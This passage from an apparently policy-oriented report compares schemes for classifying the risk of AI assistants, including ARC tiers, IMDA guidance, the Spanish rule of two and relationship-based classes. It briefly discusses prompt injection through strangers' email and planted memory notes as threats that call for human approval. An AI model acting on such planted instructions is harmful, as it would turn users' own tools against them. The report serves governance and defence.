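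Liu and colleagues use the average to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but it can't affect the result. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and one such score already rules out Tier 1. In effect, the tier is the highest of the twelve scores, unless the autonomy level raises it. Their example of a tool-using agent totals 25 points, an average of 2.08, and is in Tier 3 because it scores 3 for both system reach and data egress.

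None of the twelve dimensions records whether an agent reads text from strangers, although the risk of prompt injection depends on this. Suppose two office agents can search the same confidential files and send messages outside the company. ARC could give them identical scores even if one reads only memos from colleagues and the other reads email from anyone.

### Sorting actions instead of products

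Assigning a single tier to a whole assistant is crude, because most assistants do both trivial and serious things. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers a way to treat these tasks differently. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

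An organisation first considers how bad a failure would be, based on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone could undo its actions. It then considers how likely a failure is, which depends partly on the task's complexity and on exposure to outside systems. IMDA provides no formula for combining these factors. The organisation has to decide whether to use an agent for the task at all, which tools to give it and which actions a person must approve.

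One of IMDA's case studies shows how this can work. Dayos, a Singapore software company, has an agent that handles its internal IT requests. For each type of request, Dayos asked how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were low-risk. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer decides whether to make it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports no error rates, so it is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is safe.

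If the same questions applied to the internet bill, E could explain charges and compare prices without asking the user. It would have to ask before signing a two-year contract, even one within its spending limit, because the user might not be able to cancel.

Nannini and colleagues propose a system that would set the level of human oversight while the agent is running. Each action would start with a risk profile based on its type, and the software would adjust the oversight using live information such as the model's confidence. One refund request might therefore go through automatically while a later request of the same kind needs approval. This could reduce unnecessary prompts, but users would find it harder to predict what their assistant will do without asking.

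### Forbidding a combination

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) uses a simpler test. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) adapts Meta's rule of two, requiring a person to supervise any agent that handles untrusted content, can access sensitive information and acts automatically. A set-up either passes or fails, so there are no tiers.

The AEPD's example, an agent that answers email automatically, closely resembles Meta's Email-Bot. But the AEPD also counts changes to the agent's own long-term memory as automatic actions. On this reading, configuration C fails the test if it saves notes without asking, because it also reads strangers' emails and sees private correspondence. Many current assistants would probably fail too, because ChatGPT often saved memories unasked in Dash and colleagues' study. The strict reading makes sense as a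 defence against planted notes, but asking before every change would also hold up legitimate updates, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw.

The AEPD presents the rule as a security minimum. An organisation that starts using an agent to process personal data must also carry out a new round of risk management, including checks on whether the agent's information is up to date and whether it receives more information than it needs. The guidance doesn't address domestic use, so applying it to a household's internet bill goes beyond its stated scope.

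### Classifying by relationship

Tests of what an assistant can do mostly leave out the emotional dependence that companion chatbots can create. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) proposes classifying robots and AI agents by how deeply they are involved in four areas: computing, the physical world, social life and thinking. An assessor rates the involvement in each area as minimal, moderate or deep, and the pattern of the four ratings determines the class.

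| Class | Typical pattern | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | Significant involvement in one or two areas, little of it social | Factory robot arms, recommendation algorithms | Stronger product liability and safety certification |
| Socially-Aware Interactors | Significant involvement in at least three areas, including social life | AI tutors, companion robots | Duties of care towards the people who depend on them |
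| CPST-Integrated Agents | Deep involvement in all four areas | Possible future systems that run a city | A limited legal personhood, comparable to a company's |

The assessment depends on how people actually use a system, so a customer-service bot that becomes someone's confidant could change class without any change to its code. The AI Act's test of intended purpose could easily miss this change.

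The scheme fits always-on assistants less well. E has no body, so it can't reach the highest class no matter how much money it controls. If it deals only with bills, it is a Confined Actor, like a factory robot arm. The rules also conflict for a text-only companion. In one step of Ning and Ding's procedure, moderate social involvement makes a system a candidate for the middle class regardless of its other ratings, but the definition of that class requires significant involvement in three areas. A chatbot without memory or a body might have that in only two. Ning and Ding acknowledge that the boundaries need more work and that nobody has yet validated the combined ratings.

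They also propose protecting systems in the middle class from arbitrary deactivation, for the welfare of the people attached to them. They don't claim that the machines have moral status. For an assistant with access to money, any such protection would need a clear exception that lets the user stop the assistant at once.

### One assistant under six schemes

The next table assumes that the assistant runs on GPT-6 Astra, can talk about any topic and has as many European users as ChatGPT. It also assumes that the provider has clearly excluded the AI Act's listed high-risk uses. Entries marked † are this report's inferences from a scheme's rules. The others follow a published classification of a similar product. For example, Nannini and colleagues find that a personal assistant that drafts email and books travel mainly triggers the AI Act's transparency duties.

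| Scheme | A: text only | B: web search | C: memory, reads email | D: acts with approval | E: always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency† |
| New York's S9051B | Covered† | Covered† | Covered, with limits on using old information† | Same as C† | Same as C† |
| Digital Services Act | Not a search engine† | Very large search engine | Very large search engine | Very large search engine | Very large search engine† |
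| OpenAI's thresholds | Biology High, cyber Critical† | Same as A† | Same as A† | Same as A† | Same as A |
| ARC | Tier 2† | Tier 3† | Tier 3† | Tier 3† | Tier 3† |
| Spanish rule of two | Passes† | Passes† | Fails if it saves notes unasked† | Passes if it also asks before saving notes† | Fails without supervision† |

Legal duties increase most between A and B, when web search adds the Digital Services Act's requirements for risk assessments and audits. ARC's tier also rises at that point.

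The change from D to E matters most to anyone worried about mistaken payments, because the user stops approving each purchase. Each of the three laws puts D and E in the same class, and OpenAI's ratings don't change either. ARC's total rises from 26 to 29, but the tier was already at its maximum when the assistant could only search the web. A company that recorded only the tier would see no difference between B and E. The Spanish rule separates D from E if D asks before it saves notes.

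Some of these disagreements are reasonable. The Digital Services Act deals with effects on society, and OpenAI's thresholds deal with catastrophes. Neither should classify an assistant differently because one household lets it pay a bill. Combining all the schemes into a single score would hide these differences in aim. But it would be useful if at least one binding rule applied differently to an assistant once it started spending money unsupervised.

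### What should reopen an assessment

A user can turn C into something close to E in a few minutes by connecting a plugin and changing some settings. An assessment of C made before those changes no longer applies.

The proposals differ on when and how to reassess a system. ARC calls for a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change. IMDA suggests matching the review to the change. A reworded prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy might need a full one, and a change that affects high-stakes decisions might need an immediate reassessment. Ning and Ding would also reassess a system after a fixed period, such as twelve months, or when users report that their relationship with it has changed. These reassessments could catch gradual drift, which may occur without any single event that would trigger a review.

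For an assistant, at least four events should reopen the assessment:

| Event | Why the old assessment may no longer hold | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool that can send, buy or delete | A planted instruction can now cause an action | The provider, if the tool comes from its own directory |
| Memory switched on | False notes can outlast a conversation, and tests on a fresh account become less informative | The provider, from the account's settings |
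| Unattended runs | Nobody may be there to stop a mistake | The provider, whose software starts the runs |
| Standing permissions | Actions go ahead without individual approval | The provider, which stores the permissions |

Regulators would not see any of these events. The provider of a hosted assistant can see most of them without reading anyone's messages, because its software has to record a permission in order to apply it. But if a firm connects a plugin it built itself, the provider may see only the plugin's name and a few labels that could be wrong. Someone who runs OpenClaw on their own computer may be the only person who knows what it can do.

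No provider could test every combination of plugins its users might create, because there are more than 166 million ways to choose three from a directory of 1,000. The rule of two reduces the problem to three properties, which have only eight combinations. A provider could test examples of all eight and have its software check which combination an assistant has each time a user connects something. If a new plugin gave the assistant all three properties, the dangerous combination, the software could start requiring approval for outgoing actions. This would be more reliable than a warning, but it would require more detailed labels than MCP's current hints.

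A test of an assistant's powers can't replace the AI Act's test of purpose, because even perfect monitoring of powers would not detect a change of purpose. For example, a manager whose assistant already reads the company's inbox can ask it to rank job applicants without changing any settings. The assistant would then affect people's careers without having gained any new powers.

### Objections to classifying by powers

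Averaging scores can hide one dangerous power among harmless ones. An assistant that could empty a bank account but scored 1 on everything else would average about 1.17, the same as configuration A. ARC avoids this by using the highest score to set the tier. But the highest score can understate the risk when several moderate powers are dangerous together. The rule of two is better at detecting such combinations, although it doesn't account for how much money is at stake.

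Companies could also manipulate their scores, since ARC's own examples could be scored differently. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that makes purchases and payments but give it only 1 point for action authority, which by their definition means it can only read or advise. Its total of 15 points puts it in Tier 2. Full authority to carry out transactions would earn 3 points, raising the total to 17 and moving it to Tier 3. Blast radius is just as open to interpretation. If an assessor counted everyone who uses the internet-bill assistant instead of one household, even A would be in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

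One remedy is to rely on facts a tester can check. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Its testers used seven user accounts across four areas of the business. They used restricted accounts to ask indirect questions about areas those accounts were not supposed to reach. A tester could similarly check a spending limit by asking the assistant to exceed it. Social involvement is harder to verify. Ning and Ding expect some companies to remove obvious social cues while keeping users just as attached, so they want independent audits and a right for affected people to challenge a classification.

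A strict scheme may also put nearly everything in a high tier. Of ARC's seven example agents, four are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. A tool that suggests code to programmers is in Tier 2, although ARC elsewhere gives Tier 1 as the expected result for such tools. Liu and colleagues reply that no number of harmless properties should offset a serious one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. This is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't make a tier that contains both B and E more informative. A board that has to approve every assistant with web search may soon read the proposals carelessly, as users do with permission prompts. It would help to tie each control to the power that requires it, so that B gets restrictions on its network requests and E gets limits on its payments.

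Small firms may struggle with the cost of compliance. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency and sends the higher ones to an enterprise architecture review. MSD has 75,000 employees, while a firm of ten has no department to run such a review. Neither ARC nor Ning and Ding's proposal includes an estimate of compliance costs. Much of the work could fall to the provider, which can assess an assistant once for thousands of customers and ship it with cautious settings. A small firm would then have to assess only what it changes, and it could apply the rule of two in an afternoon. A firm that builds its own plugin for applicants' personal data would still face a real expense, but a mistake in such a plugin could hurt people outside the firm.

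Finally, new classifications may be unnecessary if authorities enforce the laws they already have. In response to New York's bill, the Business Council (2026) urged lawmakers to let the state's existing law on AI companions operate before adding to it. The Spanish guidance gives this argument some support, because the AEPD applied a test of powers without waiting for a new law. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional oversight doesn't suit agents that keep acting and adapting, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise they need. Better enforcement of a companion law also can't prevent harms that the law doesn't cover, such as a wrong payment.

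Classifying assistants by their powers doesn't require a new law. European data protection law already requires safeguards to match the risk, and the AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems to suit their autonomy. A list of what an assistant can read, change and spend would help authorities decide what those requirements mean for a particular product. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar view from product-safety law. They think a provider should first make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and then decide what type of system it is.
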